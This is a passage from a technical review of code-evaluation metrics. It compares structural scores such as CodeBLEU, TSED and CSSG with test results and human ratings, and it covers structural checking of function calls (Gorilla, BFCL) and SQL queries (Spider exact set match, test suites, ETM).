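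CSSG's advantage over TSED is also uncertain in Python, because the two values differ by only 0.002 and each has a standard error of roughly 0.017 with 7,043 triplets. Lu and colleagues found that CSSG's results correlated strongly with TSED's in C++ and Python, which suggests that the two scores depend on much of the same structure.

The researchers then compared solutions across languages, which matters when a dataset has references in only one. There were between 6,922 and 9,279 triplets for each combination, and each pair of languages appears in both directions:

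| Score | C++, Python | Python, C++ | C++, Java | Java, C++ | Python, Java | Java, Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSSG | 0.131 | 0.174 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| TSED | 0.097 | 0.095 | −0.026 | 0.131 | −0.016 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| CodeBLEU | −0.030 | −0.132 | 0.091 | −0.149 | 0.042 | −0.039 | −0.036 |
| Jaccard | 0.087 | −0.158 | 0.097 | −0.117 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
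| BLEU | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.091 | −0.091 | 0.010 | −0.034 | 0.005 |

CSSG has the highest average and is the only score that is positive for all six combinations, though it leads in only four. CodeBLEU's average is negative, so it gave slightly higher scores to wrong programs. Lu and colleagues attribute CSSG's steadier results to its use of dependences, which vary less between languages than syntax does. They acknowledge that the results still depend on how well the tool extracts dependences, and that equal edit costs may not suit every language.

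### Whether the test is fair

A correct solution may use an entirely different algorithm from the reference, while a wrong one may use the same algorithm and fail on a single edge case. Even a perfect measure of structural similarity would then rank the wrong solution higher. A low d can therefore mean either that the score measures similarity poorly or that similarity is the wrong thing to measure.

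Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, show that different algorithms are common in the same collection. They used automatic measures and language models as judges to find pairs of correct C++ solutions that differed in method, and kept one pair for each of 7,623 problems. In another labelling step, a language model found different general approaches in 3,276 pairs (43%), such as simulation in one program and bitmasking in the other. A further 2,000 pairs differed in technique, 1,672 only in data structure, and 675 in none of these. Jangra and Muresan looked for unlike solutions, so these shares don't apply to the randomly sampled triplets in the CSSG experiment.

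Jangra and Muresan also tested how well dependence graphs identify solutions with similar algorithms. They extracted the graphs with Joern, replaced variables with `VAR` and numbers with `NUM`, and compared local patterns of nodes and edges instead of computing an edit distance. They measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a pair judged similar scores higher than a pair judged different, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The graphs reached 0.657 on 100 random pairs when compared with the majority view of six language models. They reached only 0.577, the lowest of all the measures tested, on a set of 700 pairs that included 200 chosen to include difficult cases. The result doesn't transfer directly to CSSG, which compares the graphs differently, but it gives little reason to assume that similar dependence graphs mean similar algorithms.

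The way Lu and colleagues calculated d may also understate how well CSSG distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. They combined the scores from all problems, and solutions to some problems probably resemble one another more than solutions to others. That variation increases the standard deviation and lowers d. Counting how often the correct solution scored higher within each triplet would remove this effect.

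The experiment is still a fair test of similarity as a substitute for correctness. Generated code can use a different algorithm from the reference, and a scorer with only that reference has to grade it anyway. Restricting the triplets to solutions with the same algorithm would probably raise d, but someone grading generated code cannot restrict the model's answers that way.

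## How function calls and SQL queries are matched by structure

Structural matching works better when a program is short and there are few ways to write it. Two common kinds of generated code come close to this, calls to a single function (such as a weather service) and database queries. Benchmark builders can list nearly all the accepted answers, so the scorer can mark an answer right or wrong instead of measuring the share of parts that match.

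### Gorilla: looking a call up in a catalogue

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library or online service offers to other programs. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write API calls that load machine-learning models. They collected 1,645 such calls from the model libraries Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Hugging Face. Tests were little help in checking the generated calls. For example, over 40 models can classify an image, and it is hard to tell from a test whether a call loaded one equivalent to the reference model.

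The researchers' check therefore parses the generated code, finds the API call in the syntax tree, and looks for a matching subtree in the catalogue. One of their examples is this call:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

For each API, the catalogue records which arguments to compare. A generated call matches a catalogue entry if the function, the repository and the model name agree. The check skips `pretrained` because that argument is optional. Unlike CodeBLEU's subtree score, this check requires the generated code to contain one particular subtree, including its names.

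The catalogue also makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of failure. If a call fits an entry but not the right one, the model has chosen the wrong API. If it fits no entry at all, the model has invented an API. These are the results for Torch Hub when the prompt contained no documentation:

| Model | Right API | Wrong API | Invented API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4% | 32.8% | 18.8% |
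| GPT-4 | 38.7% | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude | 18.8% | 15.6% | 65.6% |
| Gorilla | 59.1% | 33.9% | 7.0% |

These models are long out of date, but the table distinguishes two kinds of failure that exact match scores as 0. The last column is reliable only if the catalogue of models is complete. The Torch Hub catalogue was, but the Hugging Face one had only 925 of about 200,000 models, so a call to a real model could be mistaken for an invented one. For Hugging Face, the researchers therefore checked only whether the other systems named the right type of task.

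In the 2024 version of the paper, Patil, Zhang and colleagues compared the check with human judgement and with execution on 100 of Gorilla's outputs. The check and a human reviewer accepted the same 78. Only 72 of the outputs ran successfully, which the researchers attribute to faults outside the API call, for example in the code that installs other software. Running the code also cannot confirm that Gorilla chose the right API, because a call that loads the wrong model may run without an error.

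### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The same group went on to build a benchmark for function calls in general, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and has to write the right call or calls. For single-turn requests, the leaderboard parses each call and checks it in five ways:

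1. The function name must be the expected one.
2. The call must include every required parameter.
3. It must not include any unexpected parameter.
4. Each value must have the type given in the function's description.
5. Each value must be on a list of accepted values for that parameter.

The following function extends an example from NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* with a number of days. Suppose the user asks for a three-day forecast for Paris:

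```text
function:  get_weather(city: string, days: integer, units: string = "celsius")

accepted:  city   "Paris" or "Paris, France"
           days   3
           units  "celsius" or ""
```

In the leaderboard's answer lists, an empty string means that the call may leave the parameter out. With `get_weather(city="Paris", days=3)` as the reference text for exact match, the two methods give these verdicts:

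| Generated call | Structural check | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(city="Paris", days=3)` | accept | 1 |
| `get_weather(days=3, city="Paris")` | accept | 0 |
| `get_weather(city="Paris", days=3, units="celsius")` | accept | 0 |
| `get_weather(city="Paris", days="3")` | reject: wrong type | 0 |
| `get_weather(city="Paris")` | reject: missing parameter | 0 |
| `get_weather(city="Paris", days=3, lang="en")` | reject: unexpected parameter | 0 |
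| `get_weather(city="Paris", days=4)` | reject: wrong value | 0 |
| `get_weather(city="City of Paris", days=3)` | reject: value not on the list | 0 |

The structural check judges the first seven calls correctly. It rejects the last call, which would probably work, because the list of accepted values doesn't include that way of writing the city.

This can also happen with the leaderboard's real data. One request in *bfcl v3*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, asks for the popularity of two software projects over time, aligned on the same timeline. The `aligned` parameter is false by default and the only accepted value is true, so the check correctly rejects a call that omits it. The projects must be given in a single comma-separated string, but the list of accepted values contains only one order, so a call that names the same two projects in the other order fails.

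Some requests need several calls. Under the rubric in *UniACE* (2026), which is modelled on the leaderboard, the calls can come in any order, but one missing or extra call fails the whole answer. UniACE uses a language model to apply the rubric, so the verdicts may vary, unlike those from the leaderboard's own program.

### What happens with other people's answer lists

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, applied the leaderboard's checker to other collections of function calls. They were building a router that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to write the right call. To train it, they had to grade calls to thousands of services, many of them private, and could not run them all. They scored the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat with the leaderboard's checker and with their own revised version:

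| Collection | Entries | Accepted by leaderboard's checker | Accepted by revised checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

The two checkers nearly agree on the leaderboard's own data and differ widely everywhere else. Agarwal and colleagues traced the differences to a few causes:

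- **Defaults:** A reference contained `limit=50` and `page=0`, and the model wrote only `limit=50`. The function's description gives 0 as the default for `page`, but the leaderboard's checker doesn't read it there.
- **List order:** The checker rejected the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference listed them the other way round.
- **Strings:** It rejected "15 June" where the reference had "15th June".
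- **Nested values:** If a parameter's type was `object`, a group of named values, the checker stopped with an error and marked the call wrong.

Because of the last fault, the structural check wrongly rejected even some calls that were identical to the reference. Exact match would have accepted these calls.

The revised checker ignores order when comparing lists and fills in defaults from the descriptions. It also accepts a multi-word string if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference. Each change could let errors through, since order matters in a list of stops on a journey, for example, and two similar sentences can have opposite meanings. Agarwal and colleagues validated their checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a language model as judge. They did not run the single-turn calls, so the table measures disagreement between two checkers, not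 the exact error rate of either.

The references can also be wrong. In ConFETTI, a set of conversations written by people, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of the 506 reference answers. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference gave the checking account's number. The team also edited 86 conversations, nearly all because a date lacked information that the reference assumed. A user might ask for a flight on 25 December, while the reference required the year 2023. *CONFETTI* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, had already made string matching less strict by scoring how closely the meanings agree, but this cannot correct a wrong account number.

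### What the leaderboard still checks by structure

The *Gorilla* project announced version 4 of the leaderboard in July 2025, which added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), this version still evaluates function calls by matching their syntax trees against a reference. The study describes the leaderboard as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because it needs no language model as a judge.

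For conversations with several steps, however, the leaderboard has simulated environments, such as a file system, so a scorer can run the calls and check the resulting state. In Agarwal and colleagues' runs of these tasks, 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call from which the model recovered. Comparing the calls with a fixed list would have marked those turns wrong because of the extra calls.

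### Spider's exact set match

In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question such as "How many dogs are under ten?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 10,181 questions about 200 databases, with a reference query for each. It also introduced a structural measure that later papers call exact set match.

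The measure splits a query into its clauses and treats each clause as a set. Take these two queries:

```sql
SELECT name, age FROM dogs WHERE age < 10 AND weight > 20;
SELECT age, name FROM dogs WHERE weight > 20 AND age < 10;
```

Both queries have the set {`name`, `age`} in the `SELECT` clause and the same two conditions in the `WHERE` clause, so they match. Exact text matching would score the candidate 0. The candidate is correct only if all its clauses match, but the benchmark also reports a separate score for each type of clause, which shows where a model goes wrong.

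Yu and colleagues left values out of the comparison, so `age < 10` and `age < 100` count as the same condition, as they would under CodeBLEU's subtree score. They did this because models at the time often got the structure of queries wrong. The best one matched only 12.4% of the references on new databases.

Exact set match rejects this pair, an example from later work on the measure:

```sql
SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts;
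SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The first query selects the latest date. The second sorts the dates from latest to earliest and takes the first one. They return the same date whenever the table has any rows, but their clauses differ.

It accepts the following pair:

```sql
SELECT dogs.name, owners.name FROM dogs JOIN owners ON dogs.owner_id = owners.id;
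SELECT dogs.name, owners.name FROM dogs JOIN owners ON dogs.owner_id = owners.age;
```

A join combines rows from two tables, and the condition after `ON` determines which rows belong together. The second query compares the owner number stored for a dog with the owners' ages, so it usually lists the wrong owner or none. Spider's scoring program accepts it because it never compares join conditions. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) describes this as an accident, unlike the omission of values.

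### Checking the matches on many databases

Running both queries on one database is an obvious alternative, but two different queries can return the same result by chance. If no dog in the table is older than nine, a query with the condition `age < 10` returns the same rows as one without it. Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk by running the queries on many databases, chosen in three steps:

1. They made small changes to each reference query, such as turning `age >= 34` into `age > 34` or dropping a condition. This gave an average of 94 altered queries per reference.
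2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each database design. These included values from the reference and values close to them, such as 34 and 35.
3. They kept a database only if it exposed an altered query that the databases already chosen had missed.

This left an average of 42 databases per reference. A candidate passes if it returns the same result as the reference on all of them. The full set of random databases exposed more than 99% of the altered queries, while Spider's original database exposed 95%. Running the reference queries on one processor took 75 minutes with the chosen databases and 1.2 minutes with the original ones.

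The researchers then graded the output of 21 systems submitted to Spider. They checked 100 queries that exact set match rejected and their test suite accepted, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference. With the test suite taken as the truth, the other two measures had these error rates:

| Measure | Wrongly rejected: average | Worst system | Wrongly accepted: average | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
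| Exact set match, repaired | 2.6% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Running on the original database | none | none | 6.5% | 9.0% |

A repaired version of exact set match, which compares join conditions, made fewer errors on average than execution on a single database, though the comparison ignored wrong values. This is a much better result than any structural score achieved on whole programs in the previous sections. Zhong and colleagues measured how well the repaired and official versions ranked the 21 systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The repaired version reached 0.91 and the official one only 0.40, so the failure to compare join conditions caused most of the official version's ranking error.

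The error rate also varied between systems. On Spider's "hard" queries, exact set match wrongly rejected 4.4% on average and 12.1% for the worst-affected system. It scored one of the better systems 8 percentage points too low and ranked five weaker ones above it.

The test suite also misses some differences between queries. Queries for dogs "younger than average" and "no older than average" return different results only if the database contains a dog of exactly the average age, and the random databases rarely did.

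### Structural matching with equivalence rules

In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) tried to fix the structural comparison. Their measure, Enhanced Tree Matching, parses both queries into syntax trees and rewrites the trees with equivalence rules before comparing them. Nine basic rules remove differences in capitalization, column order, table aliases and redundant parentheses. Another 26 cover different ways of writing the same request.

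Many of these rules apply only if the database's schema, the formal description of its tables and columns, guarantees a certain condition. For example, `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(dog_id)` skips rows in which `dog_id` is missing, so the rule treats them as equal only if the schema forbids missing values in that column. Similarly, adding `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, changes nothing if the schema requires every value in the column to be different.

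Ascoli and colleagues measured errors for seven systems on Spider and five on BIRD, a later benchmark with more complex queries. The table gives the range across systems:

| Measure | Spider: wrongly accepted | Spider: wrongly rejected | BIRD: wrongly accepted | BIRD: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on the benchmark's database | 10.0–23.0% | 0% | 11.1–17.9% | 0% |
| Exact set match | 2.8–6.1% | 3.2–17.5% | 1.1–1.7% | 20.7–28.9% |
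| Enhanced Tree Matching | 0–0.1% | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0.8–2.7% |

Exact set match did badly on BIRD largely because its parser could not read many of the queries. The metric counted those as wrong, so no system scored above 9.1%, although the best one returned the right result for 52.1% of the questions.

The choice of measure also affected which kind of system scored higher. On Spider's development set, SuperSQL beat CodeS when scored by running the queries (86.1% against 83.5%) but trailed it under exact set match (72.1% against 79.4%). CodeS is a model trained specifically for SQL, and Ascoli and colleagues explain that such models learn the benchmark's style of writing queries. Under Enhanced Tree Matching, CodeS led by only 1.5 points.

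The new measure's very low error rates call for some caution. The researchers compiled its rules by examining queries that exact set match had wrongly rejected on these two benchmarks, so other systems or databases may need rules that are not on the list. At least one rule also accepts queries that are not equivalent. It treats a query as equal to the `UNION` of that query with itself, under any schema, even though `UNION` removes duplicates. If two dogs are called Rex, `SELECT name FROM dogs` returns the name twice, but the union returns it once.

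The two studies also use different definitions of "equivalent". Zhong and colleagues treat `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(state)` as the same, and their random databases contain numbers and strings in every column. Ascoli and colleagues treat such a pair as different unless the schema rules out missing values, even if the actual table has none. This stricter standard is probably one reason they found more false acceptances when running queries than Zhong and colleagues did.

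### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most text-to-SQL work now runs the queries first and uses structure as a second check. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) calls execution accuracy a standard metric and adds exact set match because two different queries can return the same result by chance. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists execution along with several structural measures, including TSED, the score based on tree edit distance. Another survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), concludes that no single metric is enough and that the right combination depends on the system's purpose.

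The same name can refer to different measures. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, "exact match accuracy" is 0 for two queries that differ only in the order of their conditions. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* uses the same name for comparing clauses as sets, which ignores that order. A reader has to check the definition before comparing scores from two papers.

Benchmarks still check function calls for single requests mainly by their structure, but they have moved towards checking SQL queries by running them. This is because a benchmark can include a copy of its databases and run any query on them, but it cannot include thousands of private services, and running a call that places an order or sends a message would have real effects.

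### Why calls and queries are easier to match than whole functions

A function call has no loops, intermediate variables or choice of algorithm. A model also has to use the function and parameter names in the description, just as a query has to use the database's table and column names. The problem of the renamed candidate, which exact match and BLEU scored zero, therefore rarely arises. Queries can give tables temporary aliases, but a scorer can replace these with the full names.

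SQL allows more ways to write the same task than a function call does, but fewer than Python. A query specifies which rows to return, and the database system determines how to find them. Two programmers might write quite different Python loops to find the latest date, but SQL has only a few common ways to request it, and a list of rules can cover most of them. Nested queries and queries that combine several tables can be written in more ways, which helps explain why exact set match made more errors on Spider's hard queries than on its easy ones.

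Both settings also come with a document that shows which differences matter. A function's description gives the types and default values, and a schema records which columns can have duplicates or missing values. A scorer can look these facts up instead of guessing. The small reference function that returns `x + y` has no such document, and neither it nor a candidate that returns `y + x` specifies the types of `x` and `y`. The candidate is correct if they are numbers but wrong if they are strings, because Python joins strings in the order given.

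## How structural scores compare with test results and programmers' ratings

Structural matching judges function calls and SQL queries almost correctly, but whole programs are harder to judge. Researchers have compared the scores for whole programs with programmers' ratings and with the results of running the code. Some studies test whether better code-generation systems get higher average scores, and others test whether the better of two programs scores higher. The 2020 validation of CodeBLEU compared only systems, and a measure can rank systems correctly while misjudging individual programs.

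### Ranking systems by programmers' ratings

*Out of the BLEU*, a 2022 study from JetBrains Research, compared six scores with programmers' opinions of Python code. Its main dataset was CoNaLa, a set of Stack Overflow questions whose answers are mostly one line long. Five systems answered 472 questions. Sixteen programmers rated the answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem) without knowing where each one came from, and each answer received about 4.5 ratings on average.

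The table shows the average results on a scale from 0 to 100. chrF is a score from machine translation that compares runs of one to six characters. TranX is a code generator that the study ran in three versions.

| System | BLEU | chrF | RUBY | CodeBLEU | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 17.5 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 28.3 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| TranX, more training data | 31.5 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
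| TranX, more data and reranking | 33.1 | 32.7 | 46.3 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 42.8 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 59.9 |

CodeBLEU and RUBY ranked the systems in the same order as the programmers did, while BLEU ranked Codex slightly too low. But the structural scores barely changed with some large improvements. Between the baseline and the first version of TranX, the ratings rose by 18 points and RUBY by 0.2. The differences in CodeBLEU between the three versions of TranX were not statistically significant, although the programmers clearly preferred each version to the one before.

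One-line answers are a poor test of structural scores, so the study also used longer Python classes that implement cards from the game HearthStone. However, only two systems were available, and they did not differ significantly in either their CodeBLEU scores or their ratings from four programmers.

To get more comparisons, the researchers built artificial systems. They took the answers of a real system and replaced between 1% and 30% of them with answers to the same tasks that the programmers had rated higher or lower. This gave them about 80 systems for CoNaLa and 30 for HearthStone. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of the tasks to check whether one system was reliably better, first by the automatic score and then by the ratings. The table shows how often the two verdicts disagreed:

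| Score | CoNaLa | HearthStone |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 33.6% |

ROUGE-L and METEOR were also designed to evaluate ordinary text. CodeBLEU and RUBY did no better overall than such text scores, and CodeBLEU had the worst result of any score on HearthStone.

Most of CodeBLEU's errors were missed differences. On HearthStone, CodeBLEU scores did not differ significantly for 356 pairs of systems, but the programmers' ratings did for 75% of these. The scores differed significantly for 79 pairs, and only five of these differences did not match the programmers' ratings. On CoNaLa, about 5.5% of the significant differences in CodeBLEU were wrong. A significant difference in CodeBLEU is therefore fairly good evidence that two systems differ in quality, but the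 lack of one is not evidence that they are equally good.

These percentages are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Many of the artificial systems share most of their answers, so the comparisons are not independent. All the answers come from five real systems on one dataset and two on the other.

### How large a difference has to be

Papers on code generation often present a gain of one point in BLEU or CodeBLEU as progress. *Out of the BLEU* recommends ignoring gains of less than two points, even statistically significant ones. It recommends a difference of at least five points on CoNaLa and two on HearthStone before claiming with 95% confidence that programmers would prefer the higher-scoring system.

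Even the five-point rule is slightly too lenient for CodeBLEU. On CoNaLa, CodeBLEU disagreed with the programmers in 5.8% of cases when two systems differed by five to ten points, and in none when they differed by ten or more. The two datasets need different thresholds, so neither number is a safe rule for a new benchmark.

Two systems can have the same average score but very different results on individual tasks. The study gives the example of two systems with a BLEU score of 50. One scores 50 on every task, and the other scores 100 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. The second may be much more useful, because an answer that scores near 50 can be worthless. When the task was to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`, the baseline's answer, `set(['a','b','b'])`, scored 48 even though it doesn't join any strings.

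The researchers still expected scores like these to remain useful alongside tests. Someone has to write tests for every new language and type of task, and a small model may pass too few of them to be compared with another small model. Tests also give the same result to all failures. Suppose the task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary `d`. The first of these answers is much closer to a solution than the second, but both fail:

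```python
print(dict((k, v) for k, v in d.items() if v))
list(d.values())
```

The first removes every value that Python treats as false, including 0, and prints the result instead of storing it. A programmer could repair it quickly, so partial credit makes sense if the score reflects how much repair is needed.

### Ranking systems by whether their programs work

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared CodeBLEU with correctness for 23 language models, which wrote Java programs for 115 concurrency problems. In concurrent programs, several threads run at once and may use the same data. Ordinary tests often miss errors in these programs, because an error may appear only when the threads' steps happen in a particular order.

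The researchers therefore used Java Pathfinder, a model checker that works through the possible orders in which threads can run, within set limits. It reports deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever, and race conditions, in which threads use shared data without proper coordination. The researchers counted a program as correct if it compiled and Java Pathfinder found no error. They also examined 115 of the accepted programs by hand and confirmed that 106 (92%) were correct.

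They calculated CodeBLEU from its subtree and data-flow parts only, so this is a direct test of structure. These are the results for some of the models, with one attempt at each problem:

| Model | Correct programs | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 0.574 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 0.547 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 0.458 |
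| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.7% | 0.472 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 3.5% | 0.357 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 0.503 |

Across all 23 models, the Pearson correlation between these two columns is 0.72. The four models with the most correct programs also have the four highest CodeBLEU scores. Someone with only the reference programs could have used CodeBLEU to find these four, which supports using it for rough comparisons between systems.

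The structural score would have been a poor guide to how many problems the other models solved. Zephyr scores well above WizardCoder, but it solved four problems and WizardCoder solved 48. Huang and colleagues describe Mistral and Mixtral as having moderate scores and very low pass rates. This is true of Mistral, but Mixtral solved more than a quarter of the problems.

Comparing StarCoder2 with Zephyr tests the argument about weak models. Each solved four problems, so their pass rates are the same, and CodeBLEU scores Zephyr much higher. However, Zephyr's answers had 123 compilation errors, compared with 62 in StarCoder2's. Zephyr's higher score does not seem to mean that its code was closer to working, since CodeBLEU gives credit even to code that does not compile.

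Individual programs were even harder to tell apart by score. The correct programs had a median CodeBLEU score of 0.536, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of the incorrect programs. The correct programs' average score was also very close to the average for all the programs.

Concurrency errors can be invisible to both parts of the score. Take these two versions of a Java method that adds 1 to a shared counter:

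```java
public synchronized void add() { n = n + 1; }

public void add() { n = n + 1; }
```

The keyword `synchronized` lets only one thread at a time run the method on the same object. Without it, two threads can read the same old value of `n`, and one addition is lost. In tree-sitter's Java grammar, `public` and `synchronized` are both anonymous tokens inside a `modifiers` node, so the S-expressions of the two methods are identical. The variables also have the same relations, so the faulty version gets full structural scores.

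### Ranking answers to the same problem

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) measured how well several scores rank single programs. It used the CoNaLa ratings from the JetBrains study. For correctness, it used programs that Codex had written for HumanEval in four languages, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests.

Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. They compared only answers to the same question. This matters because some questions produce higher scores than others, regardless of answer quality.

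The researchers also proposed their own score, CodeBERTScore, which uses a language model trained on code. The model turns each token of the candidate and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding code and the task description. To compute precision, the scorer finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token and averages the similarities. It computes recall the same way in the other direction, then combines the two. It ignores punctuation but keeps arithmetic operators. Because the match is approximate, `x ** 0.5` gets some credit for resembling `math.sqrt(x)`, although the two expressions share only the name `x`.

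| Score | Ratings, CoNaLa | Tests, Java | Tests, C++ | Tests, Python | Tests, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| METEOR | 0.366 | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Of the nine scores in the study, CodeBLEU agreed least with the ratings, again on answers that were mostly one line long. These ratings were also noisier than the averages for whole systems. The JetBrains researchers had decided not to analyse single answers, because earlier work suggested that each would need at least 15 ratings. This noise lowers every score's correlation, so it doesn't by itself explain why CodeBLEU came last.

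The test results are a fairer trial because HumanEval problems require whole functions. CodeBLEU's average tau over the four languages is 0.32, so it put about 66% of the pairs in the right order. BLEU put about 65% in the right order, so adding syntax trees and data flow made almost no difference. CodeBLEU's Spearman correlation across all the problems together was lower than BLEU's in all four languages.

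CodeBERTScore's average is about 70%, so it also ranks many wrong programs above correct ones. For each language, the researchers used part of the same data to choose which layer of the model supplies the vectors, then tested on the rest. The older scores had no such tuning. CodeBERTScore also needs a graphics processor, and its results depend on which model produces the vectors.

METEOR and chrF had a higher average correlation with the test results than CodeBLEU did, and like CodeBLEU they need no tests or graphics processor. The usual defence of structural scores is that they need little computation and no tests. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this, noting that writing tests by hand takes a lot of work and that few datasets have them. That is a reason to use some automatic score, but not a reason to choose CodeBLEU over simpler comparisons of text.

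Later learned scorers do not use a reference program. *MATCH* trains a model to judge how well a program fits the task description, and *CODE-DITING* trains models to reason about whether the program does what the description specifies. Neither penalises a correct program for being structured differently from a reference solution, but both require the user to trust a model's judgement.

### A test with checksums

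*Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) tested similarity scores on decompilation, a kind of code translation. A compiler turns source code into low-level instructions for the processor, and a decompiler tries to reverse this. The decompiled code has to do exactly what the original did, which gives a clear standard of correctness.

The researchers used Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, to generate 1,024 random C programs. Each program calculates a checksum, a number that depends on the values it computes along the way. The experiment then had these steps:

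1. A compiler turned each program into processor instructions, once without optimisation and once with strong optimisation.
2. Meta's LLM Compiler, a language model with 13 billion parameters, translated the instructions into LLVM code, a form between source code and processor instructions.
3. A compiler turned the result back into processor instructions.
4. The researchers ran the new program and compared its checksum with the original.

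They also calculated BLEU and CodeBLEU between the original instructions and the new ones. This was possible only for translations that compiled.

| Optimisation | Correct | Wrong | CodeBLEU, correct | CodeBLEU, wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 338 | 228 | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| strong | 643 | 276 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Without optimisation, the wrong translations had a slightly higher average CodeBLEU score than the correct ones, and the correlation between score and correctness was not significantly different from zero. With strong optimisation, the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.18 for BLEU, which compared sequences of up to four tokens. But CodeBLEU still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the results.

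A small error can escape notice. In an example from Näumann and colleagues, a decompiler may mistake the instruction `lea`, which calculates a memory address, for one that reads the value stored there. The decompiled program then looks almost the same as the original but computes something different.

This experiment is weaker evidence about CodeBLEU on ordinary source code, because processor instructions form a long list with little of the nesting that a syntax tree describes, and random programs are unlike those that people write. The checksums are a strong test of these programs because they reveal errors that no one had thought to look for.

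### Telling related programs from unrelated ones

A structural score might measure resemblance well even if it measures correctness poorly. *CrystalBLEU* (2022), by Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel, focuses on resemblance. Unrelated programs in the same language share many token sequences because the language requires them. Almost every Java program, for example, contains a closing parenthesis followed by an opening brace. CrystalBLEU therefore works like BLEU but leaves out the most common sequences, usually the top 500.

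*CrystalBLEU* measures how clearly a score separates pairs of programs that solve the same problem from pairs that solve different problems. This measure, called distinguishability, is the average score of the first kind of pair divided by the average score of the second. The paper reports that its new score distinguishes similar code from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU, an earlier variant of BLEU for code.

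Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison in the first version of their paper, with 1,000 pairs of each kind in each language:

| Score | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 |
| CodeBERTScore | 9.56 | 9.13 |

CodeBLEU's low ratio means that unrelated programs already score fairly high. The structural parts are a likely reason, because unrelated programs also share many small subtrees and simple data-flow relations. This function calculates the area of a rectangle:

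```python
def area(w, h):
    p = w * h
    return p
```

It has nothing to do with adding two numbers, but it gets 1.00 on both structural parts when compared with the small reference function.

A higher distinguishability ratio does not necessarily mean a better score. If all related pairs score 0.72 and all unrelated pairs score 0.50, the ratio is 1.44. Squaring every score raises the ratio to 2.07 but keeps the pairs in the same order and adds no information. Zhou and colleagues showed that they could raise the ratio for their own score to 10,000 in this way, and concluded that distinguishability cannot replace tests or human ratings.

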